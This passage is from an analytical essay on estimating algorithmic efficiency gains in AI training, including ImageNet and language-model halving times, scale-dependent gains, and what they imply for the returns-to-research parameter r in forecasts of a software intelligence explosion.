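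Compute also grew over the same years, which makes the contribution of algorithms harder to isolate. Suppose, for simplicity, that loss depends on compute through a single exponent, that training compute quadruples every year (1.39 log points), and that better algorithms add 0.99 log points a year. Researchers can measure the total fall in loss across models, but the split between compute and algorithms depends on the exponent. If the true exponent is 20% higher than the fitted one, compute explains more of the fall, and algorithms contribute only 0.59 log points a year, a halving time of 14 months instead of 8.4. If the exponent is 20% lower, the halving time is a little over five months. An error of 20% in either direction therefore gives halving times that span most of the published interval. The choice of which models to include can also bias the estimate.

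### Retraining with and without a change

An experiment avoids this difficulty by holding the other inputs constant. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a model, train it again, and measure how much compute it now needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small model of 3.6 million parameters that used the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They compared the versions at the lowest loss that all of them could reach.

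Each component reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Moving the layers that rescale the model's internal signals reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues compared their full modern design with an LSTM, the type of language model transformers replaced, the gain was 7.9, whereas the product of the separate gains was 21.7. They suggest that modern components work better together, so an old part hurts performance more in a modern model than it did in its original one. The 7.9 figure is also uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and reading the gain from individual runs gives 5.9.

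Unlike the fitted curves, retraining shows what caused a gain. But it counts only the changes that researchers thought to test, at scales within their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, so their total of 7.9 excludes any gain from better data.

The approaches can give very different estimates for a single innovation, such as the transformer. Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer to their fitted curve and estimated a gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed on a translation task and found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a model from three years earlier, but their figure also includes the effect of everything else that had changed in that time.

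### What the residual contains

Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity by subtracting the part of output growth that more labour and capital explain. The remainder is often called technological progress, but it includes the effects of any unmeasured factors. Efficiency growth estimated from a fitted curve is the same kind of residual. The equation accounts for model size and the quantity of data or compute, and attributes any other improvement over time to algorithmic progress.

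Better data is the most important part of this residual. In the language-model equation, D is the number of words, regardless of quality. If a developer discards the worst half of a text collection and a model trained on the rest does equally well, data efficiency doubles in the equation, just as it would with a better learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Changes in evaluation methods can also enter the residual, though Ho and colleagues consider them too small to explain the result.

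Epoch AI argues in a later overview that most of the progress may come from data. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the gap between them would be about a millionfold, which seems far too large for their design differences to explain. Over the same period, developers moved from unsorted web text to filtered and computer-generated text aimed at particular skills, and spent billions of dollars on it. Training a model to imitate a larger one can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute.

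The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so this kind of saving depends on somebody having already paid for that more expensive run. The experimental evidence on data is also more modest than the argument requires. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a large comparison of training datasets found that most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although its creators claim a factor of ten for their own. Epoch AI itself notes that some estimates of progress remain very fast after excluding models trained on synthetic data or by imitation. Data quality clearly explains some of the progress, but nobody has yet measured how much.

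That share affects r through the denominator. If a laboratory's own researchers design better filters, the gain is a return to research effort. If the laboratory buys examples written by outside experts, part of the gain comes from spending that a count of research staff leaves out, and dividing by staff growth makes r too high. Automated researchers on fixed hardware could keep designing better filters, but they would not necessarily have more money to buy examples.

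### ImageNet at sixteen months and at nine

ImageNet allows the best comparison of the approaches because two of them cover it over overlapping years. In one, the compute required halves every 16 months, or 0.52 log points a year. In the other, it halves every nine months, or 0.92 log points a year. Dividing these rates by the staff growth of 0.86 used earlier gives r values of 0.60 and 1.07, which fall on opposite sides of the simple threshold.

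Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why they find faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. The first, that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, doesn't seem to explain the difference. They argue that early models could reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to have saved little, whereas no practical amount of compute would have brought an early model to the accuracy of recent ones. The target does matter at the top of the range. In their calculations, the halving time is 6.7 months at 80% accuracy, counting only the model's first guess, and 0.67 months at 88%. But at 60%, an easier target than AlexNet's score of about 63%, they still find 7.7 months, far below Hernandez and Brown's 16. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months.

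The other reason is that modern software libraries run the same operations faster. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library does not change that count, even though retraining AlexNet with modern tools could have given the old model the benefit of later progress. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly estimated compute from each model's design, dataset and number of passes over the data, which a faster library would not change either. Faster libraries can therefore explain a gap in training time or cost much better than a gap in FLOP.

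Erdil and Besiroglu also used a different sample, which excluded models whose architectures came from an automated search, such as EfficientNet. But if Hernandez and Brown's series had stopped in 2018, before EfficientNet, its 25-fold gain would have implied nearly the same pace as the full series. A simpler possibility is that the two results do not conflict, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

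### A correction to r that changes the measure

Tom Davidson used this gap to lower an estimate of r. He reached his central value of 1.2 through a series of adjustments. He started from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it to allow for new capabilities, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. He then reduced it to about 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. Next, he multiplied 3 by 9/16, which gives 1.7, and finally lowered the result to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen over time.

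The factor of 9/16 accounts for growth in hardware. Researchers have had more computing power every year, and some ideas work only at scales that were previously out of reach. During a software intelligence explosion, hardware would stay the same, so this supply of new ideas would run out. Davidson took the 16-month figure to exclude such gains because it holds the level of capability fixed.

This interpretation is Davidson's, and neither ImageNet study proposes it as the cause of the gap. The design of Erdil and Besiroglu's study gives it some support. They cite Paul Christiano's concern that some progress consists of adapting algorithms to bigger computers, and they studied models at the scale of their original publication so that such advantages would show. Nobody has measured how much of the difference between nine and 16 months this effect accounts for, but Davidson's factor attributes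 all of it to hardware scale.

Because r is proportional to the growth rate in its numerator, multiplying by 9/16 is the same as replacing the nine-month rate with the 16-month rate. The correction lowers r by 44% by changing the measure of progress, without adding information about how research effort produces progress. Lowering r is reasonable, since gains that need ever more hardware should not count in a scenario without more hardware. But the size of the correction is a guess, and Davidson applied it to a number that already included allowances for capability and later training, about which ImageNet provides no evidence.

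### What has revised the older figures

The field has changed since the estimates made before 2025. Their data end between 2019 and 2023, and they leave out nearly everything developers do after the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform as well as conventional models trained with about ten times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

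Ho and colleagues' best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain, needs the most caution. It comes from extending the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023, and no comparison between models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. The newest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which also involves a long extrapolation from small experiments. The paper compares the two totals as if they covered the same years, but its own total covers about two more years, so annual rates make a fairer comparison.

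| Estimate | Period | Basis | Compute requirement halves every | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Fixed score, images | 16 months | 0.52 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Fitted curve, images | 9 months | 0.92 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Fitted curve, text | 8.4 months | 0.99 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Retraining, published estimates and extrapolation | 11 months | 0.74 |
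| Epoch AI | Recent years | Judgement, including later training | 3.6 months | 2.30 |

The last row is a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It is faster than the others partly because it includes training done after pretraining, so it does not contradict the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining alone. Epoch AI also reports Parker Whitfill's objection to the fitted-curve method, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Because they do not, the method could overestimate or underestimate growth, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the fitted one.

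## Gains that depend on the scale of training

Most of these rates come from curves fitted on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, measured efficiency rises whenever developers buy more chips for larger runs, even if researchers find nothing new. Dividing that rise by the growth of research staff credits researchers with progress that came from the extra chips, so the estimate of r is too high for a scenario in which the hardware stays fixed.

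### How a gain can grow without a new idea

A scaling law splits loss into two parts. The irreducible part reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The reducible part falls as a power of training compute. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) for an old method and a′ × C^(−α′) for a new one. The compute-equivalent gain f then satisfies:

a′ × (C/f)^(−α′) = a × C^(−α)

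Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gain grows. With a power of 0.3, for example, ten times as much compute doubles the gain.

The exponent of C is the slope of ln f against the logarithm of the old method's budget. The slope against the logarithm of the new method's budget is α′/α − 1, which is somewhat larger. The larger slope fits the historical record better, because the budgets that grew were those of the new models developers actually trained.

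If both methods and budgets change over time, the measured gain grows for two reasons:

growth of measured gain = growth from new methods at fixed compute + slope × growth of compute

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or 1.41 log points. With a slope of 0.3, the last term is 0.42 log points a year. Dividing total efficiency growth by staff growth of 0.86 therefore adds about 0.49 to r that doesn't come from new ideas. With experiment compute in the denominator, which then grows by 1.15, it adds 0.37.

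A method whose gain is growing may have come from research done years ago. The growth-rate formula matches this year's rise in efficiency with this year's rise in effort, and it does not distinguish a new discovery from an old one that has become more valuable.

### What the scaling experiments measured

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such gains by training three designs at many sizes. The modern Transformer and the "retro" Transformer had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTM had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The retro Transformer reversed four changes that developers had adopted since 2017, including those to the activation function and to the way the model encodes each word's position. The researchers trained all three designs on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

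For each design, they took the lowest loss at every level of compute above 10^16 FLOP, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. In the formula above, the exponents for these two designs give a slope of 0.28 against the LSTM's compute and 0.39 against the modern Transformer's.

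The two Transformers scaled almost identically, and so did Transformers with a newer and an older optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes since 2017 save a roughly constant proportion of compute. The small difference between the scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, could still matter over large increases in compute. It implies a slope of about 0.045, which would raise a gain of 1.3 at the scale of the experiments to about 2.2 with 100,000 times more compute.

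Another gain that depends on scale came from a better division of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. They assumed the published Chinchilla loss formula was correct and did not train models to test the switch. Their equation gives almost no waste near 10^19 FLOP, a factor of about 1.9 at 10^21, and about 7 at 10^23.

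That calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows which rule many of them used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that builds on these findings, treats the switch as correcting a single mistake in an area that developers otherwise kept close to optimal. If so, the switch is a poor guide to future research, because developers can correct the same mistake only once.

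### From 3,360 to 88%

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, mainly a factor of two from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain.

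The 88% is the share of progress that came from methods whose gains vary with scale. It includes gains that developers could have had without growing compute, including much of the Transformer's. At 2017 compute, the modern Transformer has a gain of 77, and mixture-of-experts doubles that to about 150, which is about 62% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The totals people cite come from different versions of the paper. The first version, in 2025, gave 6,930 for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400 when extended to 2025. The 2026 revision gives 3,360 for 2012 to 2023. The extrapolated total fell by about half even though the measured gaps between LSTM and Transformer grew slightly, from 6.3 to 7.9 at the higher loss and from 26 to 29 at the lower one. The revision changes r much less than it changes the total. Spread over 11 years, the two totals for 2012 to 2023 are 0.80 and 0.74 log points a year,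 so r is 0.94 or 0.86.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D approximation. In the paper's formula, a Chinchilla gain of 3.7 corresponds to a run of about 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves over little more than one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated them by almost five. Even the gap of 29 may involve some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches the loss at which that gap is measured at several times 10^17 FLOP, while the largest LSTM used about 10^17.

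A small error in the slope has a large effect over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without holding that loss fixed, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the loss in the region they had measured. The narrower range corresponds to 0.56 to 0.95 log points a year and an r between 0.65 and 1.11, which includes the simple threshold of one.

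The statistical error is much smaller than this, at most 0.001 for each exponent, but it covers only the fit of a curve to these training runs. According to the paper, tuning, the data and the assumed irreducible loss probably cause larger errors, although varying that loss between 1.6 and 2.2 changes the total less than the exponent gap does. Tuning is the most serious problem for the comparison with LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few tried to scale LSTMs in the same way. A better LSTM recipe could have a steeper curve, which would reduce the gap most at large scale.

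Some checks make a gross tuning error less likely. The main comparison uses a one-layer LSTM, which scaled better than a two-layer version. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and the main experiments leave it off. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech-recognition study by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, but they cite other studies in which different architectures and optimisers hardly changed the exponent. Sanderson and colleagues, whom they also cite, estimate that the Transformer's gain was 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP, somewhat below the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues give for 2017.

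The decomposition may also treat some gains as constant when they depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The advantage is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10^20 in the other, while the decomposition uses a constant factor of two. Using 7 would raise the total gain to about 11,800 times and the share from scale-dependent methods from 88% to 97%. The studies differ on how quickly the advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues chose a factor of two because several earlier comparisons found gains of that size or smaller.

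All of these results concern pretraining loss, and there is less evidence about the methods that developers apply after pretraining. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works better at larger scales, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models level off earlier. But no experiment has produced a curve of gain against compute for this kind of training. Data filtering may have the opposite pattern. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scales but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Such a method has a negative slope, so growing compute would make measured progress too slow instead of too fast.

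### The same models against different references

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method against which researchers measure the gain. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, with only the compute growing from year to year.

The gain of these models grows exponentially when measured against an LSTM. The first version of the paper estimates the growth at about 63% a year, or 0.49 log points. Against an ordinary Transformer without mixture-of-experts, the gain is always two, so progress is zero. Against a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the gain hardly changes around 10^19 FLOP and then rises at an increasing rate. Dividing these growth rates by staff growth of 0.86 gives the same models an r of 0.57 against the LSTM and 0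 against the ordinary Transformer.

Both answers correctly describe how much compute the reference algorithm would need to keep up. The LSTM would fall further behind every year, but no laboratory would train one today, and a growing advantage over LSTMs does not help automated researchers who already use Transformers. For a forecast, the useful reference is the best method available at the start of the period, because only improvements on that method are still to come.

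Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer as the reference divides every value of the metric by a number that grows with compute. This changes the metric's growth rate, whereas dividing by a constant would not. The condition r × ε > 1 is unit-free, but it can still depend on the choice of reference because it assumes that more efficiency produces more research labour at a stable rate. The advantage over an obsolete method has no stable relationship with research labour.

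### Three rates of progress

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues contain at least three rates, and published summaries often mix them up.

The gain at fixed small compute applies to a researcher who has the same modest compute budget in 2012 and 2023. The paper estimates it at less than a factor of 100 over that period, which is at most 0.42 log points, or a factor of 1.5, per year. This includes a measured factor of 7.9 and allowances from the literature for mixture-of-experts (2×), better ways of splitting text into units (1.68×) and better data (up to 3×).

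The gain at fixed frontier compute is the improvement from 2012 to 2023 for someone who had a 2023 compute budget all along. Nobody had that much compute in 2012, so the estimate relies on extrapolating how an LSTM would have performed at that scale. The estimated gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the same research as finding 2.5 times a year at frontier scale, which is faster than either version's total for 2012 to 2023 implies.

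The gain along the moving frontier measures what happened as both methods and budgets changed. Over the whole period it is also 3,360, because the LSTM is both the starting point and the reference, and its gain over itself is one at any scale. At fixed 2023 compute, the Transformer's full advantage arrives in 2017, while along the moving frontier only part of it arrives that year and the rest follows over the next several years as budgets grow.

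The table shows the gains for the whole period and for the years after the Transformer appeared. The total of 3,360 does not include the allowances for data and text splitting, so the table leaves them out to make the rows comparable. This lowers the gain at small compute from under 100 to 16. The annual rates are derived from the paper's figures.

| Compute | Gain, 2012–2023 | Log points a year | Gain since the Transformer, 2017–2023 | Log points a year |
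|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, small | 16 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Fixed, 2023 level | 3,360 | 0.74 | 9.5 | 0.38 |
| Moving frontier | 3,360 | 0.74 | 44 | 0.63 |

The increase from 77 to 3,360 is a factor of about 44. This factor is slightly too low because the 77 already includes the minor changes made in later years.

A software intelligence explosion would start from the compute of the largest laboratories and hold it fixed, so the middle row is the closest match. With staff growth of 0.86, that row gives an r of 0.86 if the period includes the introduction of the Transformer and 0.44 if it starts just afterwards. The Transformer therefore accounts for about half of the annual rate. The law of motion assumes smooth progress, and an average over eleven years cannot show how often discoveries that important occur.

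The r of about 0.1 relies on a rate of 0.09 log points a year, which comes from spreading the factor of 2.6 for "scale-independent" progress over eleven years. That factor is what remains of the frontier gain after dividing by the entire contributions of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and its annual rate matches none of those in the table. Even the smallest models in the experiments gained about sixfold from switching to a Transformer, so the division removes a gain that needed no growth in compute. A researcher with a fixed small budget would have gained at least 16-fold rather than 2.6-fold.

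The factor of 2.6 roughly measures progress at small compute after 2017. Spread over those six years, it gives a rate of 0.16 log points a year, almost twice the 0.09 estimated over eleven years. The higher rate still leaves out any improvement in data. The 0.09 is therefore too low as a measure of how quickly software improves on fixed hardware, whether that is a single small machine or a large data centre.

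### The case that r is too high

The case that historical data overstate r for a software-only explosion has four premises:

1. Estimates of r use the growth of measured efficiency over years in which training compute was rising.
2. Part of that growth came from existing methods whose gains increase with compute.
3. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay fixed, so this part would stop.
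4. At fixed compute, researchers would find new methods no faster than they did while compute was rising.

If all four hold, r at fixed hardware is lower than the historical estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.99 log points a year for language models, which corresponds to an r of 1.15. Their equation uses the same pair of scaling exponents for every model. Because later models were also larger, any advantage that a newer method gained from scale would look like progress over time. Subtracting 0.42 log points a year for compute growth leaves 0.57 and lowers r to 0.66. The fitted exponents give a slope of 0.39, which raises the subtraction to 0.55 and lowers r to 0.51. Both results are below the simple threshold, while the original estimate is above it. The size of the correction depends on the extrapolated slope, and the correction applies in full only if Transformers had an LSTM-like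 reference throughout the data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research input both triple each year, so r is one. On that assumption, self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper estimates from recent productivity surveys that the actual rise is at most about 9%. Subtracting the same 0.42 log points from efficiency growth would lower r to 0.62 and raise the requirement to about 25%.

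The paper's value for how strongly capability responds to efficiency, 6.5, has a related weakness. It comes from the relationship between index scores and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute would. According to the paper, this assumption fails if algorithmic progress favours large scales. The 6.5 would then describe only the response to compute, and the response to better algorithms could be different.

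An appendix to the paper takes the argument to an extreme. The usual model equates capability with effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed, capability can rise without limit as algorithms improve. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T², and better algorithms have no further effect until compute grows enough for T to exceed A.

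Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves it there. If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. An economist who assumes the usual model would calculate efficiency as capability divided by compute and find that it had doubled from 100 to 200, although nobody had improved the algorithms.

In that situation, measured efficiency grows exactly as fast as compute. With growth of 4.1 times a year, the growth-rate formula would give an r of 1.64, which suggests rapid acceleration, even though further research would not improve capability at fixed compute. Automated researchers could keep producing better algorithms, but no one would have the hardware to use them.

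This model is an illustration, and it is more extreme than the experiments support. The Transformer already saved compute in the smallest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. In their power laws, a better method yields a smaller gain at a smaller scale, but no ceiling exists beyond which algorithms stop mattering. Still, the model shows that a historical series of capability and compute cannot rule out an r of zero at fixed compute, however fast measured efficiency has grown.

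### Why researchers may have found large-scale methods

The same appendix gives an objection to the fourth premise. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A laboratory whose budget quadruples every year has little reason to spend time on methods that help only at last year's scale. Researchers also have little reason to invent methods for budgets far beyond their own, since they could not test them. On this view, the best algorithms fit the available compute because researchers looked for algorithms that did.

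Economists use the term directed technical change for inventors' tendency to concentrate on techniques that use whichever resource is becoming more plentiful. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have a reason to get more out of a fixed budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares their situation to that of academic groups, which already work with limited hardware. Progress might still accelerate rapidly on fixed hardware, but that would depend on research changing direction, and past progress at fixed compute would be a poor guide to the speed of the acceleration.

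The reply holds only if many methods that would help at a fixed budget remain undiscovered. The small gains from changes made after 2017 are weak evidence against this, because developers had adopted those changes for ever larger models, and a search aimed at small training runs could have different results.

The paper's own example of measuring efficiency offers some support. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is 0.94 log points a year, more than twice the upper limit for small-scale progress from 2012 to 2023. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the replacement of LSTMs contributed nothing to this gain. However, training time also falls when programmers use chips more efficiently, which does not reduce the number of FLOP, and progress towards one fixed target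 may not carry over to other training runs.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise or lower expectations of a software explosion. Using the first version's figures, it calculates that the 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks to 155-fold when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of the remaining gain comes from the Transformer. If the future resembles the past, progress on fixed hardware should be correspondingly slower.

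If each level of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, past discoveries at smaller scales are weaker evidence of how many remain to be found at larger ones. In Forethought's example, an intelligence explosion begins with training runs of 10^32 FLOP, and researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10^27. The returns to research would then depend on how much hardware a laboratory had when its compute stopped growing, so a single historical value of r could be too high for some starting points and too low for others.

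Growing compute may also have helped researchers recognise good ideas. A new method has to beat an established one that others have spent years tuning. Poor settings can hide a 10% advantage in a small experiment, but a 100-fold advantage would be obvious even in a careless implementation. Forethought infers that larger experiments reduce the judgement needed to spot a promising method. If so, subtracting slope × growth of compute from measured progress doesn't remove all of hardware's contribution, because some of the remaining discoveries would have come later, or not at all, without larger training runs.

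A laboratory with fixed hardware can still make its largest training run bigger, which weakens the third premise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other development work. A laboratory could therefore make its largest run up to ten times bigger without buying more chips. With a slope of 0.39, that would multiply a scale-dependent gain by about 2.4. The laboratory could do this only once, and it would have to give up nearly all of its experiments.

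## Progress on one task and general efficiency

The compute that a new method saves depends on both the task and the size of the training run. A method that greatly reduces the compute needed for one skill may save little on another, and an AI researcher needs many skills. Task-specific efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given score on one task. General efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a stated level on all the tasks that research requires.

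Nearly every published rate is task-specific, because researchers have to measure performance on some task. Erdil and colleagues describe software efficiency as a many-dimensional quantity that researchers infer from data and compress into a single multiplier. They warn that beating a narrow benchmark may come to take little compute while there is less progress on a broader one.

### How an average can hide a bottleneck

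Suppose AI research consists of writing code and judging which experiments are worth running, and a model must score 70% on a test of each. With current methods, a model reaches that score in coding after 10^22 FLOP of training and in judgement after 10^24. A new method cuts the coding requirement to 10^21 and leaves the judgement requirement unchanged. Coding efficiency has risen tenfold, but a laboratory still needs 10^24 FLOP to train a model that passes both tests, so general efficiency hasn't changed.

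Averaging the two tests would show progress even though general efficiency didn't improve. The geometric average of a tenfold gain and no gain is 3.2. If the change took a year, that is 1.15 log points, and dividing by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 1.34. The coding test alone gives 2.68, and general efficiency gives zero. Different weights don't solve the problem, because any average that gives coding some weight will show progress.

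Progress on one skill helps more when the cost of running the model is what limits research. Suppose a project uses one unit of compute for coding and one for judgement. If coding becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, a gain of 1.8. Even free coding could only double efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the same formula for a training process with two necessary parts whose costs add up:

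1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second part, the elasticity of A to A₂ falls towards zero. In the coding example, it drops from 0.5 to 0.09 after the tenfold gain. If research labour is proportional to overall efficiency, r on the coding measure must then be more than 11 to meet the condition r × ε > 1. The paper calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the cost.

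A laboratory can reduce the bottleneck by changing how it does research, for instance by writing more code and testing ideas instead of relying on judgment. Tadepalli's parameter σ measures how far such substitution can go. His model gives every automated task the same efficiency, but his formula for combining tasks also works when efficiency differs between them. The table shows the formula's results for two equally important groups of tasks when only one group improves.

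| Gain on the improving tasks | Geometric average of both gains | Gain in research output, σ = 0.61 | Gain in research output, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

When tasks improve unequally, the geometric average equals the true gain only if σ is one. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, and the average overstates progress throughout this range. The error is small when gains differ modestly between tasks, but large when one group of tasks improves much more than the rest.

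### Estimates of r for different kinds of software

If the task didn't matter, estimates of r from different fields should be similar. Erdil and colleagues studied five kinds of software: programs for chess, image recognition, reinforcement learning, logical satisfiability (SAT) problems, and linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. For the fields other than chess, the table's growth rates of research input are calculated from the paper's doubling times and its simple ratios of growth rates.

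| Software | Output measured | Growth of efficiency, log points a year | Growth of research input, log points a year | r, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2013–2024 | Playing strength, converted into computing time | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Training compute for a given accuracy | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Practice needed for a given score | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
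| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Solving speed on the same hardware | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solving speed on the same hardware | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli derives a 95% interval from the standard error of 0.15. Only SAT solvers have a range entirely above one. Most ranges overlap, so the data give little reason to rank the fields.

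The values of r also have little to do with how quickly the software improved. Image recognition became more efficient at more than twice the rate of SAT solvers, but its r is less than half as large. This is because the denominator of r is the growth rate of research input, which Erdil and colleagues measured, outside chess, by the number of people publishing on a subject. That number grew about eight times as fast for image recognition as for SAT solvers.

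The high value for SAT solvers depends on a particularly rough measure of progress. The measure is based on a study that concluded better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that software efficiency had also doubled every two years. They note that some SAT problems became easier much faster than this and others much more slowly.

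For chess, the estimation method matters more than the choice of field. Dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 2.4, about three times the paper's estimate, and would place chess second in the table instead of last. The paper's lower figure comes from 255 data points. Each of the other fields' estimates rests on one average rate and a loose prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The results for image recognition and reinforcement learning are close to their growth-rate ratios of 1.45 and 1.66. Nobody can tell whether a longer series would lower them as much as it lowered the figure for chess.

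The chess estimate also depends on the conversion between playing strength and compute. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and Erdil and colleagues count a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, on the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish. If a doubling corresponded to 82 points instead, the same games and research effort would give an r of 1. A modest error in the conversion could therefore move chess across the threshold even if research input were estimated perfectly.

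Tadepalli also lists two 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put r at 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Both use training efficiency as the output. Earlier studies found similar rates of progress in the two fields, 0.92 log points a year for computer vision and 0.99 for language models, so most of the gap in r probably comes from the research input, which these estimates measure by counting published papers. Dividing 0.99 by the growth of laboratory staff instead gives an r of 1.15 for language models.

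These differences show why the breadth of the input should match the breadth of the output. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count either the people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers r. A narrow count also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work on research productivity the paper builds on, wanted to study the falling price of light. They gave up because progress had come from generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a research series that covered them all.

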